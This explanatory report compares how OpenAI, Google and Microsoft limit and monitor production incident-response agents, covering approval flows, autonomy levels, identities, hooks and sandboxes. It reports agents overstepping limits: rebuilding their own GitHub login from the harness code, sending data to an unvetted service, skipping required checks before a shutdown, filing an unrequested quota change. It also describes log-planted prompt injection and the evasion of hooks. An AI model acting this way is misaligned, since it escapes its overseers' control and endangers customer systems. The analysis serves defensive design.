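In OpenAI's sample incident, the agent finds that a recent code change cut the number of connections to a data store from 64 to 8, leaving 143 requests waiting. It proposes rolling back to the previous version, and an engineer presses a button to approve. The approval only records a decision, so the checkout stays broken until somebody carries out the rollback with other tools. At the sample's rate of about 782 failed checkouts a minute, a ten-minute delay would mean about 7,800 more failures.

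The delay protects against a wrong diagnosis, and Google has measured time saved by read-only assistance alone. But some diagnoses need an action to confirm them. For example, restarting one replica to see whether its errors stop is a test that may also fix the problem, and a read-only agent has to ask someone else to do it.

A fixed list can also give the agent the wrong things to read. OpenAI's example takes the repository and its token from a settings file, so they are the same for every alert. If the fault comes from another service, the agent can't see the code that caused it. When the incident ends, the application deletes the agent's session and sandbox, but the token in the settings file keeps working until it expires or somebody revokes it.

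Adding the rollback tool to the list would remove the delay, but the agent would then have it in every incident, including those that a rollback would make worse. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent avoids this by offering temporary elevation to write access. With MCP, an agent that has found the cause still doesn't get a rollback tool until its next request carries a credential with wider rights or the harness connects it to another server that offers the tool.

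## Changes allowed only against an open incident: Google's production agents

At Google, an agent that has found the cause of a fault asks a separate program to make the change, instead of receiving a rollback tool. The program makes the change only if the request passes several checks, including that it concerns an open incident. *AI in SRE*, a 2026 Google paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes this arrangement. They work for Google and give few measurements, so the paper is better evidence of what Google has built than of how well it works.

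### From an alert to a proposed change

AI Alert, a read-only system, intercepts an alert before a person sees it. Within about two minutes, its agents query monitoring data, logs, recent changes and a map of service dependencies. They attach their findings to the alert, with links to the source data. An engineer on the 2025 Google podcast *The One with AI Agents, Ramón Llamas, and Swapnil Haria* says that whoever is on call typically takes three or four minutes to reach a desk, so the findings should usually be there first.

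AI Operator, the agent that can propose a mitigation, runs several investigations in parallel, guided by examples of how engineers handled similar incidents. The on-call engineer can follow its reasoning and redirect it at any step. If it can't find the cause, or the case falls outside its limits, it passes its notes to a person.

AI Operator can choose from only a few mitigations. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso and Medrano Llamas, 2026) describes a closed set of standard classes, such as draining traffic, rolling back, restarting and adding capacity. It also walks through a simulated outage in which a command-line assistant proposes restarting a task. The engineer finds the plan solid and approves it, but the restart fails, and the fault turns out to be in a recent configuration change. AI Operator allows for such mistakes by waiting a set time after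 each mitigation and investigating again if the alert hasn't cleared.

### The checks before a change

AI Operator sends its chosen mitigation to the Actuation Agent, also called Actus, which handles every autonomous change Google's agents make to live systems. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe the limits it enforces as deterministic, so despite its name it seems closer to an ordinary program than to a model choosing its next action. AOI also separated planning from execution, but its Executor ran any command that matched a permitted pattern, whereas the Actuation Agent first checks the state of the live system.

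It first offers agents "a curated, dynamically filtered registry" of mitigation tools. This limits which tools agents can find, but the paper doesn't specify the filtering rule. The list might depend on the service, on the caller's permissions or on the type of incident, as it can in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent. The paper also doesn't measure how many tools the filter hides or how often it hides one needed for an incident.

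The later checks, rather than the filter, are probably the main protection against a harmful change such as wrongly draining a cell (a group of machines that serves part of the traffic). Google also runs an MCP server with a broad set of production tools, and AI Operator reads runbooks that are likely to name draining and the other usual mitigations.

The agent submits its choice as a request for evaluation. The Actuation Agent fills in the parameters and turns the request into a concrete plan, because nobody can check an instruction as vague as "drain the failing cell". Google applies the same standard when it tests its agents each night on recent incidents, counting a proposed rollback as correct only if it names the right program and version.

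The program then does a dry run, which predicts the result of the plan without changing anything. Google requires every tool meant for agents to support dry runs. Suppose three cells can each handle 1,000 requests a second and each is receiving 600. Draining one sends its traffic to the other two, which then receive 900 each, so the plan is safe. That prediction holds only for the traffic at that moment, so if a person takes ten minutes to approve the plan, the program should repeat the dry run.

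The Actuation Agent also verifies that the change is justified by confirming that it targets an open incident. A check like this would have blocked the deletion of PocketOS's database, which no incident called for, if Railway's API had accepted deletions only from the program making the check.

Another check looks for concurrent actions. In the three-cell example, two agents could each ask to drain a different cell, and each dry run would show enough capacity. If both drains went ahead, the remaining cell would receive 1,800 requests a second and fail.

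If the risk score is high or the live system looks abnormal, the Actuation Agent can withdraw the requesting agent's permission to act alone and send the plan to an engineer for approval, instead of refusing the request. Barrett and colleagues recommend this kind of "maybe" because a strict yes or no puts too much pressure on an access system. Allowing human approval reduces over-blocking, since an unusual but necessary mitigation can still go ahead. They also warn that an approval is of little value unless the approver feels able to say no, which may be hard during an outage when the plan looks plausible.

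Once a change is under way, the Actuation Agent polls the system to see whether it has worked. Engineers also have an emergency stop, the "Red Button", which can pause all agent actions in progress, block new ones or withdraw permission to act without approval across the whole company. Unlike the weekly review of breakglass use, it works while the agents are still acting. In a large outage, though, withdrawing that permission would send approval requests to engineers who are already busy.

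None of these checks verifies the diagnosis. Text planted in a log could lead AI Operator to conclude that a healthy cell is failing, and draining that cell could pass every check as long as the other cells had room for its traffic. The damage would be limited, but the real fault would continue.

### Levels of autonomy and changing risk

Google describes how much an agent may do alone on a scale from L0 to L4.

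| Level | Monitor | Investigate | Approve a change | Carry it out | Direct a response with several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, manual | Automated | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| L1, assisted | Automated | Automated | Person | Person | Person |
| L2, partial | Automated | Automated | Person | Automated | Person |
| L3, high | Automated | Automated | Automated | Automated | Person |
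| L4, full | Automated | Automated | Automated | Automated | Automated |

The paper's table has a column headed "Mitigate", but the text makes clear that this column concerns approval. OpenAI's example incident agent is at L1 on this scale because an engineer still has to carry out the rollback after approving it.

An agent can hold different levels for different work. AI Operator needs approval for critical operations (L2) but may act alone in minor incidents (L3). To move up a level, an agent must show a sustained success rate on incidents for which people have verified the right mitigation. Such records used to be scarce. An engineer on Google's podcast said in 2025 that in 99% of incidents the company did not know what the person on call had done to fix the problem. Google now suggests a description of the fix when an engineer marks an incident as mitigated, and the engineer accepts,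 corrects or rejects it. Reviewing a description is much less work than writing one, though a tired engineer may accept one that is only roughly right.

A level has to depend on current conditions as well as the type of action, because the same action may be safe at one time and risky at another. If the three cells receive 800 requests a second each at the daily peak, draining one leaves 1,200 for each of the others. That is 200 more than they can handle, so a mitigation that was safe in the morning would now spread the outage. Carlesso and Medrano Llamas give the example of a rollback, which is generally safe but not while the service is receiving a new configuration. Rollbacks may also become riskier as agents write more code. If dozens of changes have gone out since the last good version, returning to it can remove a security fix along with the fault.

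Google assesses risk at the time of the request, taking into account current deployments, other active incidents, the time of day and how much the service has used of its error budget (the amount of failure its owners have agreed to tolerate over a period). The invented shop's table can't account for these conditions because it gives each tool one fixed rating. A fixed rating could still serve as a minimum that the live assessment can raise but never lower.

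It isn't clear how much Google's agents do without approval. In the 2026 interview *Matt Zelesko and the Future of SRE*, Google's head of SRE says the company "definitely" wants a human in the loop for mitigation and is "fairly limited" in what it lets agents do in production. That is hard to reconcile with L3 unless L3 covers only a few kinds of minor incident. AI Operator has run on thousands of incidents, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't report how many it handled alone or how often its mitigation was right.

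### Time saved during investigation

Google's published gains come from helping people investigate. Both are reductions in mean time to mitigation, the average time until the harm stops.

The smaller gain, 10%, comes from the Incident Hypothesis feature. When somebody declares an incident, it reads monitoring data, logs, runbooks and similar past incidents, then suggests one likely cause and ways to verify it. A person still approves and carries out any change. Google measured the effect with an A/B test, in which some incidents get the feature and others don't, so this is fairly direct evidence that read access alone helps.

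Investigation Dashboards produced the larger gain, roughly 44% for supported incidents. A dashboard gathers the relevant evidence on one screen and runs automated checks, drawn from more than a hundred written by product teams. Access is again mostly read-only, but an engineer can also start a runbook's remedy from the dashboard, so some of the time saved may come from acting faster. The paper doesn't describe the comparison behind the 44%. "Supported" incidents are presumably those for which a team has already written suitable checks, and such a tool should help most with familiar faults, so the figure is unlikely to hold for incidents in general.

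Davidovič used simulations in *Incident Metrics in SRE*, a Google report, to show that mean time to mitigation is poorly suited to judging improvements. Incidents vary so much in length that a few long ones can hide a real gain or create a false one. Benninghoff (2025), in *Measuring Incident Duration*, simulated how many incidents a test needs to detect a reduction. With 100 incidents in each group, the test detected a true 10% reduction only about 9% of the time, compared with 96% of the time with 4,000 in each group. For a 50% reduction, 100 incidents in each group were enough.

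Google may well have enough incidents to confirm a 10% gain. An engineer on its podcast estimated that the company might have 1,000 a day, which would fill two groups of 4,000 in just over a week if every incident were suitable. The paper doesn't give the size of its test or a margin of error. Benninghoff treats 100 incidents as about a year's worth for one organisation, so the invented shop would need 80 years to confirm a gain of the same size.

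Meta's *Teaching AI to Fight Fires* (2026) reports a larger reduction, 60% in the time from detection to mitigation, for an investigation agent used on more than 1,000 incidents in Meta's recommendation systems. Even if both companies' figures are too favourable, they suggest that a good part of an outage is spent finding out what is wrong, and an agent can help with that without permission to change anything. Neither of Google's figures measures what AI Operator and the Actuation Agent add by carrying out changes.

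### Who can open an incident

Before they built these agents, Google's engineers had recommended granting access only for a verified reason. Barrett and colleagues suggest tightening such a rule in stages. A company might first let support workers see customer records only when they have an open ticket, and later limit each worker to the records of the customer concerned, for a limited time and with that customer's approval.

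The loosest version of the rule would require only that some incident is open, which at 1,000 incidents a day would almost always be true at Google. The requirement that an action must "target" an open incident suggests that the action has to relate to that particular incident, but Papapanagiotou and colleagues don't explain how the Actuation Agent decides whether it does.

Requiring a very close match between the change and the incident would cause over-blocking. Suppose the invented shop's incident lists only the checkout, but the cause is a bad release of the payment service. A program that allows changes only to the checkout would block the right rollback. The shop could extend the rule to services that the checkout depends on. It could also have the on-call engineer add the payment service to the incident, which takes a moment but leaves a record of who widened the agent's access and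 when.

Opening an incident at Google is easy. In *Adventures in SRE-land*, Newson (2017) describes declaring one during a first stint as the engineer on call. Newson and colleagues decided the problem was genuine and might affect more than one customer, then created an entry in the company's incident management tool. Google's *Incident Response* advises engineers to "Declare incidents early and often". That is good advice when an unnecessary incident wastes only some attention, but it becomes riskier when the same entry helps to unlock changes to live systems.

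The rule also gives people a reason to declare false incidents. According to an engineer on Google's podcast, incident response uses the same tools as routine work, such as draining a cluster before moving a service. If an agent could use them only against an open incident, someone who wanted its help with a move might declare a false incident. The rule would have to accept an approved maintenance record as an alternative justification.

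Newson closed the 2017 incident once the rollback had ended the harm. Forgetting to close an incident leaves the justification for further changes in place, but closing it too early may leave the agent unable to undo its own mitigation, because sending traffic back to a drained cell is another change to the live system.

Google's accounts don't establish whether an agent may open an incident. Its MCP server lets agents update an incident's status, which may include reopening a closed one. *AI in SRE*, a shorter post by Malesevic and Heiser with the same title as the paper, describes an agent that detects unusual behaviour and triggers an alert, which automated handlers may then mitigate. But an alert is not yet an incident. In Google's *Incident Management with Adrienne Walcer*, the company's lead for incident management explains that an alert calls for some thinking and diagnosis to find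 out whether there is a real problem. If alerts opened incidents automatically, that step would be skipped. The open-incident check would then confirm only that a record exists, and one agent's alert could justify another agent's change.

An attacker could exploit this by planting text in a log that leads an agent to open an incident about a healthy cell and then ask to drain it. This would be another confused deputy problem, in which the agent had opened the incident that justified its own request. The attacker might not need to reach the logs. Google's Detectr system groups complaints from social media, support requests and forums into outage reports for its engineers. Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that the effort of complaining filters out noise, but it wouldn't deter somebody who wanted to fake an outage. False complaints waste a little time when an engineer reads the report, but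 they would help to authorise a change if reports opened incidents automatically.

Incident records opened automatically are less of a problem when a person decides on the change. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an AWS team whose monitoring opened a ticket. An agent diagnosed the problem in under 14 minutes, and the engineer on call chose what to do about it. Reads make up 96.9% of that agent's tool calls. In *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP*, Theofilos Papapanagiotou of Amazon (not the Google author of the same surname) proposes that any change should require a ticket link, a stated reason, a dry run and human confirmation. A person would then still have to confirm any change made under a false ticket. At Google's L3, nobody confirms the change, so it matters much more who opened the incident.

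Google could allow only people to open incidents. It already gives agents identities separate from those of its staff, so that no agent can perform an action meant only for humans. But an agent would then have to wait the few minutes it takes an engineer to reach a desk, and an automatic first responder is meant to avoid that delay. A less restrictive rule would forbid an agent to act on an incident that it had opened itself. However, two agents that read the same planted text can make the same mistake, so one could open a false incident and the other act on it. The incident record therefore has to come from a trustworthy source, a condition the RACG experiment also applies to approvals.

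The invented shop could set different rules for different mitigations. A fixed alarm, such as checkout errors above 5% for three minutes, could automatically open an incident and allow the agent to restart one replica. Because the alarm only counts errors, text planted in a log can't trigger it, although an attacker able to cause real errors still could. The agent could fail over the database only after an engineer had declared the incident.

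## Tools chosen by incident and credentials issued per call: Azure SRE Agent

Google's Actuation Agent looks for an open incident just before it makes a change. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent uses an incident's details much earlier, to determine which agent responds, which tools that agent has and whether it must ask before acting. Microsoft sells it to companies that run their systems on Azure, its cloud platform, and uses it on its own services. In 2026 Microsoft reported that it had deployed more than 1,300 of these agents, which had mitigated over 35,000 incidents and saved more than 20,000 engineering hours. That is roughly 34 minutes per incident. Microsoft doesn't explain how it estimated the hours, or how often an agent made the repair itself.

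### How an incident selects an agent

A company can set up several custom agents, or sub-agents, within one Azure SRE Agent. Each has its own instructions, tools and reference documents. A response plan connects one kind of incident to one custom agent. According to Microsoft's *Incident Response Plans*, a plan can filter incidents by severity, affected service, type and words in the title. It also sets whether the agent proposes changes and waits for approval (Review mode) or makes them itself (Autonomous mode). Together, a response plan and its custom agent act as a task template, and the incident record determines which template applies.

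Microsoft's example company has two services: an API gateway (the entry point that passes requests to other services) and a PostgreSQL database. P1 is the most severe level of incident.

| Plan | Incidents it catches | Custom agent | What such incidents usually need | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| api-high-sev | P1 and P2 on api-gateway | DeploymentAnalyzer | Source code, deployment history, often a rollback | Review |
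| db-critical | P1 on postgres-primary | DatabaseExpert | Deep log analysis | Autonomous |

A P2 incident on postgres-primary matches neither plan. It might still reach an agent through the quickstart plan, which the product creates when a company first connects its incident system. Microsoft advises companies to delete that plan once they have their own, because overlapping plans can send an incident to the wrong custom agent or process it twice. If two agents handled the same outage, one could roll back the release while the other was still analyzing logs from before the rollback. Deleting the quickstart plan removes the overlap but may leave the P2 incident with no responder, so somebody has to check that the filters cover every incident exactly once.

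The filters also depend on the label an incident arrives with. If the API fails because the database has run out of connections, the incident names api-gateway and therefore goes to DeploymentAnalyzer, which has the wrong tools for this fault and a rollback readily available. A custom agent can pass the case to another one that an administrator has specified. According to Microsoft's documentation on custom agents, the next agent receives the whole conversation, including every earlier tool call and result. This avoids repeating the investigation, but any text planted in a log also reaches an agent with different tools, much as Costello's ticket did in ServiceNow.

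Administrators can also choose which uploaded documents each custom agent may use. For example, they can give DatabaseExpert only the database runbooks. OpenAI's example agent lacked this limit because it mounted one folder for everything.

### One identity behind every custom agent

Microsoft's sample definition of a database specialist gives it two tools, one that queries logs and one that runs Azure's command-line program. The second is much broader than the narrow tools Microsoft started with. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, the agent can run any command a person could run there, except deletions and anything that touches Key Vault, Azure's store for secrets. Locks that a company has placed on a resource also apply to the agent. The only other limit is the permissions of its managed identity, an account that Azure creates for a program so that nobody has to handle a password.

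A custom agent's tool list would therefore be a much stronger limit if each custom agent had its own identity, but apparently none does. Microsoft's identity documentation describes one customer-managed identity per Azure SRE Agent, which the agent uses for all operations on Azure resources, and the definition of a custom agent has no field for another. msandbu (2026) confirms in *Getting started with Azure SRE agent and some success stories*, a practitioner's account from October, that sub-agents share their parent agent's identity.

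Shortening the tool list therefore does not narrow the credential. If the shared identity is allowed to restart the API and fail over the database, DeploymentAnalyzer can do both once it has the command-line tool. The list limits access only for custom agents that have no general tool of this kind. Even then, the list may be incomplete, because an administrator can let a custom agent load skills, which are reusable procedures that can add tools.

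Outside Azure the separation is somewhat better, since each connected system has its own login. A custom agent without the GitHub connector can't use the GitHub login. With the AWS connector, which Microsoft announced on its *azure sre agent* blog in November 2026, a company can connect its staging and production accounts separately, each with its own role, but all AWS connections share the same tools and approval settings. Relaxing an approval rule for staging therefore relaxes it for production too, and only the role in the production account can still block the call. AWS's logs also record the same session name for every investigation by a given agent, so they show which agent made a call but not for which incident, whereas Google attaches the case number to the access itself.

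Microsoft suggests creating separate SRE Agents with different identities. The company in the example could have one for the API and one for the database, so that DeploymentAnalyzer could not fail over the database. The drawback is that neither agent could follow a fault from one service into the other. In November Microsoft announced that its agents could work with other teams' agents, which should restore some of that ability but also makes it possible again for one agent to enlist another.

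### Reader, Privileged and borrowed authority

When a company creates an agent, it selects a permission level, Reader or Privileged, and the resource groups (sets of related Azure resources) that the agent may work on. Microsoft's *Agent Permissions* describes Reader as suited to diagnosis. Privileged adds the right to change resources, with roles that depend on what the selected groups contain. For example, if they contain container apps, the agent gets the right to manage them.

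Reader access allows some changes. At both levels, the agent can acknowledge and close alerts and update monitoring settings across the whole subscription, the larger unit to which the resource groups belong. Microsoft grants this right so that the agent can handle alerts without further setup. As a result, an agent with no permission to restart anything can still silence alarms, including those for services outside its resource groups.

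Diagnosis often needs only read access. In one of msandbu's cases, users of an Azure service behind Cloudflare saw a Cloudflare error page. The service's containers were all healthy, and people had spent a long time going through its logs. The agent found that a certificate had failed to renew automatically and had expired, so Cloudflare refused to forward traffic.

But a Reader agent can read only what somebody has already collected, so someone has to anticipate what it will need well before an incident. A Microsoft engineer who helped a customer prepare a web server for a Reader-only agent reports on the same Microsoft blog that the available evidence mattered more to the diagnosis than the model did. Azure doesn't collect the server's request logs or the records of application crashes by default, and the agent can't run a command on the machine to fetch them. The collector also picks up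 new request logs only about every five minutes, so the agent's data is always slightly out of date during a fast-moving outage.

When a Reader agent needs to change something, it can ask to use an agent administrator's credentials, which Microsoft calls the on-behalf-of flow. The agent first tries the command with its own identity, and Azure denies it. The agent then explains what it wanted to do and shows a "Grant permissions" button, which differs from the "Approve action" button for commands its own identity could run. If an administrator of the agent clicks "Grant permissions", the agent repeats the command with that person's credentials. The command still fails if the administrator doesn't have the rights to run it. Ordinary users see the message but can't use the button.

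How long the agent can use an administrator's authority depends on the kind of work. Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent* states that the agent returns to its own identity once the operation is complete. The *Agent Permissions* page adds an exception for deep investigations, in which the agent stores the administrator's token, encrypted, and reuses it for every operation until the investigation ends. An administrator who means to authorise one restart may therefore authorise every later operation in that investigation. The request names a scope, but in Microsoft's example that scope is the general interface for managing Azure resources, not the one app that needs scaling.

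This is close to Hardy's compiler, which held rights from two sources. It is better because a person sees a request and the log records who granted it. But administrators may not think hard about such requests when something is broken. In another of msandbu's cases, users couldn't log in to their remote desktops because the file storage was full. The agent listed the steps to fix it, and msandbu "just gave it permissions to fix it on its own".

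Borrowing also requires an available administrator. If an alert triggers a Reader agent at three in the morning, the agent can investigate at once but has to wait for one before making changes. A company that doesn't want this delay has to choose Privileged, which gives the agent the right to make changes at all times, for every incident and every custom agent.

### Allow, ask and deny

Administrators can set rules on individual tools within what the identity permits, and these rules are call checks. Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies* gives a sample set that blocks any command-line deletion, requires approval before the agent applies a new configuration, and lets it list resources freely.

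Only global rules can deny a command or ask for approval. Rules for one custom agent or one conversation can only allow. To deny database commands to DeploymentAnalyzer alone, a company therefore has to leave the tool off that agent's list or write a hook. An allow rule overrides an ask rule, and any user can add an allow rule for the current conversation. Matching commands then run without approval, even in Review mode. Microsoft presents this as a temporary override for an on-call engineer. It is convenient in an outage, but it lets the person asking for a change waive the approval for it. In Autonomous mode, an ask rule has no effect because the harness approves the call automatically.

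Hooks are checks that a company writes itself, as a script or as instructions to a model. In *Agent Hooks*, Suri (2026) presented them in March as a way to prevent dangerous operations without building separate software. A hook can run before or after a tool call, but only one that runs before can stop a deletion. A script can check the whole command and its circumstances, so it can test for conditions that matching tool names can't detect.

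The hooks described in Microsoft's *Agent Hooks* leave much room for mistakes. If a hook crashes, the call goes ahead unless the administrator has changed the default. The call also goes ahead if a hook that uses a model returns output in the wrong format. Hooks on the main agent check the launch of a child agent but not what the child then does, so a company has to set rules for the child's actions globally or on the child itself. A script hook that returns "allow" overrides even a global deny rule, although only administrators can create hooks and the system logs each override.

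Microsoft acknowledges that hooks that look for forbidden text can be evaded. Its sample script blocks the usual command for deleting a folder and its contents, but Microsoft notes that a slightly different spelling of the same command would get through. It recommends policies and run modes where a rule must be enforced. Policies have a similar weakness, because the general pattern for shell commands covers Azure's command line and Kubernetes commands but not Python, which needs its own rule. An administrator who forbids deletion in the shell may not realise that a Python script could request the same deletion. Blocking it would then depend on the shared identity's permissions.

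### Four incidents and a rebuilt runtime

In *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment*, published in August 2026, Microsoft explains why it rebuilt the system in which the agent runs. Four incidents prompted the change, none of which involved an attacker:

- When its GitHub login expired, the agent read the harness's code, worked out how to log in, got a researcher to complete the process and saved the new tokens.
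- Asked to interpret a screenshot without a tool for reading images, it sent the picture to a free text-recognition service on the public internet.
- It came across a customer's credential in a code repository, repeated it in its report and stored it in memory, marked as not to be used.
- Told to run five safety checks before shutting down virtual machines, it lost access to the logs after the third and shut one down anyway, because the case resembled an earlier one.

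In the original design, the harness, the credentials and the code the model wrote all shared one machine, so the agent could read the harness, the program that was supposed to control it. Microsoft has since moved the model's code and tools into a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating system kernel. The harness runs elsewhere, and the agent can't read or change its files. By default, the microVM can't connect to outside addresses that the company hasn't approved.

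Programs inside the microVM still have to log in to other systems, but Microsoft lets them use a credential without holding it. When the agent runs a command to upload code to GitHub, the upload program requests a login in the normal way and receives a placeholder. The request then passes through a proxy outside the microVM, which checks that the placeholder belongs to this tool call and hasn't been used before, and that the request is for the approved operation on the approved repository. The proxy inserts a real, short-lived credential only if all these checks pass. A copied placeholder won't work afterwards, and even during the call it wouldn't work for a different GitHub repository.

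This goes further than OpenAI's example agent, which also keeps its GitHub token out of the sandbox but uses the same token for every alert until it expires. According to Microsoft's security documentation, the underlying managed identity tokens last about an hour. The agent's means of using them expires after one call. The same documentation is inconsistent about where the real token goes. In one step, an identity service issues it to the tool's process, but in a later passage, the proxy attaches it so that tool code never handles it. If the first description is right for some tools, other code in that process might be able to read the token during the call.

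The new runtime would have stopped the agent from building its own GitHub login. It does less to protect the credential in the customer's repository, because the agent had permission to read the data that contained it. Microsoft is internally testing a filter that removes secrets from a tool's output before it reaches the model, but the filter can only catch secrets it recognises. Issuing a credential for each call also doesn't prevent an agent from making a wrong call that its permissions allow, as happened when an agent shut down the virtual machine.

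### When the tool is missing

The screenshot incident is relevant to how much a discovery filter can achieve, because the agent needed to read an image, had no tool for it and found another way. It sent a picture from an alert to a company that Microsoft had never vetted. The picture was a test image, but it could have been a customer's data. Microsoft calls the agent's reasoning perfectly reasonable.

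Lacking an image reader increased this agent's exposure, because it had a general way to send requests and an open network. An approved image reader would have kept the picture inside the company. In this case, over-blocking made the agent less secure as well as less useful, although a crude count of surplus tools would make it look safer.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a search for sandbox escapes in transcripts of the company's recent internal evaluations of unreleased models. Where an evaluation ran inside its sandbox tooling, Anthropic found no model that had broken through to outside resources. It did find models that had used mistakes in the sandbox's setup, though none of this compromised any outside system. Microsoft's agent likewise used what its environment had left open. Anyone who hides a tool from an agent should expect it to look for a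 substitute, and should check what else the agent can reach.

Microsoft responded by restricting the agent's network access in the new runtime. The agent may still try to call the text-recognition service, but the connection fails. This protection depends on the customer's settings. According to msandbu, a customer can limit the agent to named outside services or let it communicate with everything, which would presumably allow it to reach the text-recognition service again.

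Anthropic has added a classifier to its evaluations that checks whether a model is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it or unexpectedly gaining internet access. If so, the classifier blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Ending the task does little harm in an evaluation, but during an outage it would stop the repair. An incident agent therefore needs a way to report what it lacks and continue with the rest of the work, as Google's AI Operator does when it passes its notes to an engineer.

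Azure SRE Agent doesn't always encourage this. A child agent can't pause to ask a user for approval. If a hook requires approval after a child's tool call has run, the harness withholds the result and tells the child to try another approach. That is an odd instruction for an agent already inclined to work around obstacles. The web server guide does better with a sample skill that tells the agent to name the missing evidence and ask an operator for it. But the skill is only text in the prompt, and Microsoft said in August that a prompt can't guarantee what an agent will do.

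### Scoring the action and checking the caller

To prevent another mistaken shutdown, Microsoft is building a guard that scores the risk of each proposed change before it runs. The guard works outside the agent's reasoning and considers the operation, the target, and the evidence for the change. It would rate restarting a disposable test machine that has clearly stopped responding as low risk and let it go ahead. It would require review before the agent shut down a machine that live services depend on or acted on a check that never finished.

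Unlike Google's Actuation Agent, which doesn't verify the diagnosis, Microsoft's guard is also supposed to check whether the evidence is current and whether more than one source supports it. In the virtual machine incident, a simple program could have noticed that two of the five checks were missing. But most incidents have no fixed list of checks. Deciding whether a few log lines justify failing over a database takes judgement, and if a model makes that judgement, planted text could mislead the guard as well as the agent. Microsoft says it prefers fixed rules to a model's judgement, and that this is the least settled part of its design.

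The rebuilt system also takes account of who is asking. Several people usually share one Azure SRE Agent, and Microsoft had warned that in an earlier setup, anyone with access to the agent effectively inherited the rights of its managed identity. A junior employee could use the agent to do things that Azure would not let the employee do directly. Shared memory could lead to the same result more slowly, because something a junior user teaches the agent could later influence an administrator's session.

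Microsoft sets up the agent's environment according to the caller's role before the model starts reasoning. Readers can watch the agent but not direct it. Users can chat with it but can't change its shared behaviour. Operators manage the shared configuration, and administrators can approve or delegate powerful actions. The role determines which tools and MCP servers the harness mounts, which resources the sandbox can reach, which memory the agent can read or write, and which credentials the proxy may supply. The environment can limit the agent to less authority than the caller has, but the agent must never have more.

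This makes the role a discovery filter, and a stronger one than Okta's because it also covers memory. It has the same weakness as Okta's, though, because a person's role doesn't change with the task. When an alert starts the agent, there is no caller, so the response plan has to limit what the agent can find by using a custom agent, which runs under the shared identity.

A feature that Microsoft previewed in November avoids most of these problems by doing less. A developer can start a session from the page for one container app, and the agent works with the developer's own identity. It asks before it reads anything, it can't change the app, and Azure deletes its sandbox when the session ends. The agent has no permissions of its own that anyone could use, but it also can't respond to an alert when the developer is unavailable.

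### Autonomy for the most severe incidents

Microsoft gives conflicting advice about when an agent should act without approval. In its guide to response plans, it recommends Autonomous mode for P1 outages and Review mode for less severe alerts. Autonomous is also the default for a new plan, although the same guide suggests starting in Review. Microsoft's *Run Modes* recommends Review for production systems and critical infrastructure, which is where P1 outages tend to happen. According to the August account, every change currently needs human approval, reads run without it, and the system blocks deletions.

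That last statement can't describe everything the product permits, because in the policy documentation Autonomous mode still approves calls automatically, and msandbu listed it in October as an option for new agents. Microsoft calls the approval rule "our current production boundary", which probably refers to how it runs the agent on its own services. Even so, the August account isn't entirely consistent, because it also says that agents can already take low-risk actions unattended. Perhaps that applies only where Microsoft is trying out the new guard.

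The mode and the permission level are separate settings, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. The table shows what happens when an agent tries to restart a service and no policy or hook applies.

| | Reader | Privileged |
|---|---|---|
| Review mode | An administrator has to lend authority | Someone has to approve |
| Autonomous mode | An administrator has to lend authority | The restart runs at once |

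Only one of the four combinations lets the agent make the change alone. By combining Autonomous mode with the Reader level, a company could follow the advice on P1 outages and still have a person involved in every restart.

The advice on P1 outages is harder to defend for a Privileged agent. Severity indicates how much harm a delay would do, which is a real argument for autonomy when customers can't pay, but it doesn't indicate how much damage the repair could do. In Microsoft's example, DatabaseExpert acts alone on the main database, where a mistaken failover can lose recent writes, while DeploymentAnalyzer needs approval for a rollback that is usually easy to reverse. This would be sensible if DatabaseExpert could only query logs, which is the only work described for it in the example. If it also has the command-line tool and a Privileged identity, the two modes should be swapped. The invented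 shop should instead set approval by type of repair, so that even in a P1 outage the agent could restart a replica alone but not fail over the database.

### Gaps that Microsoft has found

Microsoft acknowledges that its controls are incomplete. Besides the unfinished guard and the filter for secrets, it mentions two recently closed gaps. In one, an action blocked in one tool was still possible through another channel that bypassed the hooks. The virtual machine shutdown had also taken a path that the approval policy never covered. Microsoft's reviewers now ask of every agent platform whether the same effect can be achieved another way. That is hard to answer completely when an agent has a shell, Python, several connectors and child agents. The account gives no figures for how often the new controls fail or block something the agent needed.

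The other gap was that MCP servers could expand what their tools do after a company had approved them, and MCP had no mechanism to detect this. Suppose the invented shop approves a tool that searches one customer's orders, and a later version accepts a request for all customers' orders. A policy that allows the tool by name still allows it, because the name hasn't changed. Microsoft doesn't describe its fix. Comparing each tool's definition with the approved one would catch a new input like this, but it wouldn't catch a change to the server's code that left the definition the same.

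## Narrow tools or open search: what Microsoft learned about usefulness

Whoever writes a tool list for incident response has to guess what will break. The guesses are good for faults the company has seen before, but a new fault may require a log, command or document that nobody thought to include. A tight discovery filter therefore does the most harm in unfamiliar incidents, when engineers most need help. The Azure SRE Agent team reached this view after building the narrow version and giving it up, some months before Microsoft published its account of the rebuilt runtime.

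### From a hundred tools to five

The Microsoft engineer sanchitmehta (2025), in *Context Engineering Lessons from Building Azure SRE Agent*, recalls that the team didn't trust the model with live systems at first. It gave each action its own tool, with its own safeguards, and had more than 100 tools within two weeks. The team added a tool whenever a user ran into a case that none covered, a safeguard whenever the agent misused a tool, and an exception whenever a safeguard interfered with proper work. The agent handled the cases the team had prepared for but did badly on most others.

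The team then tried two very broad tools, one that runs any command in az, Azure's command-line program, and one that does the same for kubectl, the Kubernetes equivalent. This shortened the prompt and gave the agent every operation in both programs; the old tools had covered only some. Both programs were also in the model's training data, whereas the model had only descriptions of the custom tools to work from. The agent ended up with five core tools, and sanchitmehta reports that it became more reliable but gives no figure for the overall change.

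In one case, a deployment of Microsoft's own AI infrastructure was failing, and the engineers asked the agent to debug it. The agent found a quota error in the logs, looked up the subscription's limits, chose the right category of support request and filed a ticket. The next morning the team had an email confirming a larger quota. The old design would have got stuck because it had no tool for support requests and no specialist for that service.

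The example also shows the risk. The engineers had asked for a diagnosis, and the agent also requested a change to their account's quota. They were pleased with the result, but a quota can protect a company from runaway spending, and the description doesn't mention anyone approving the request before the agent filed it.

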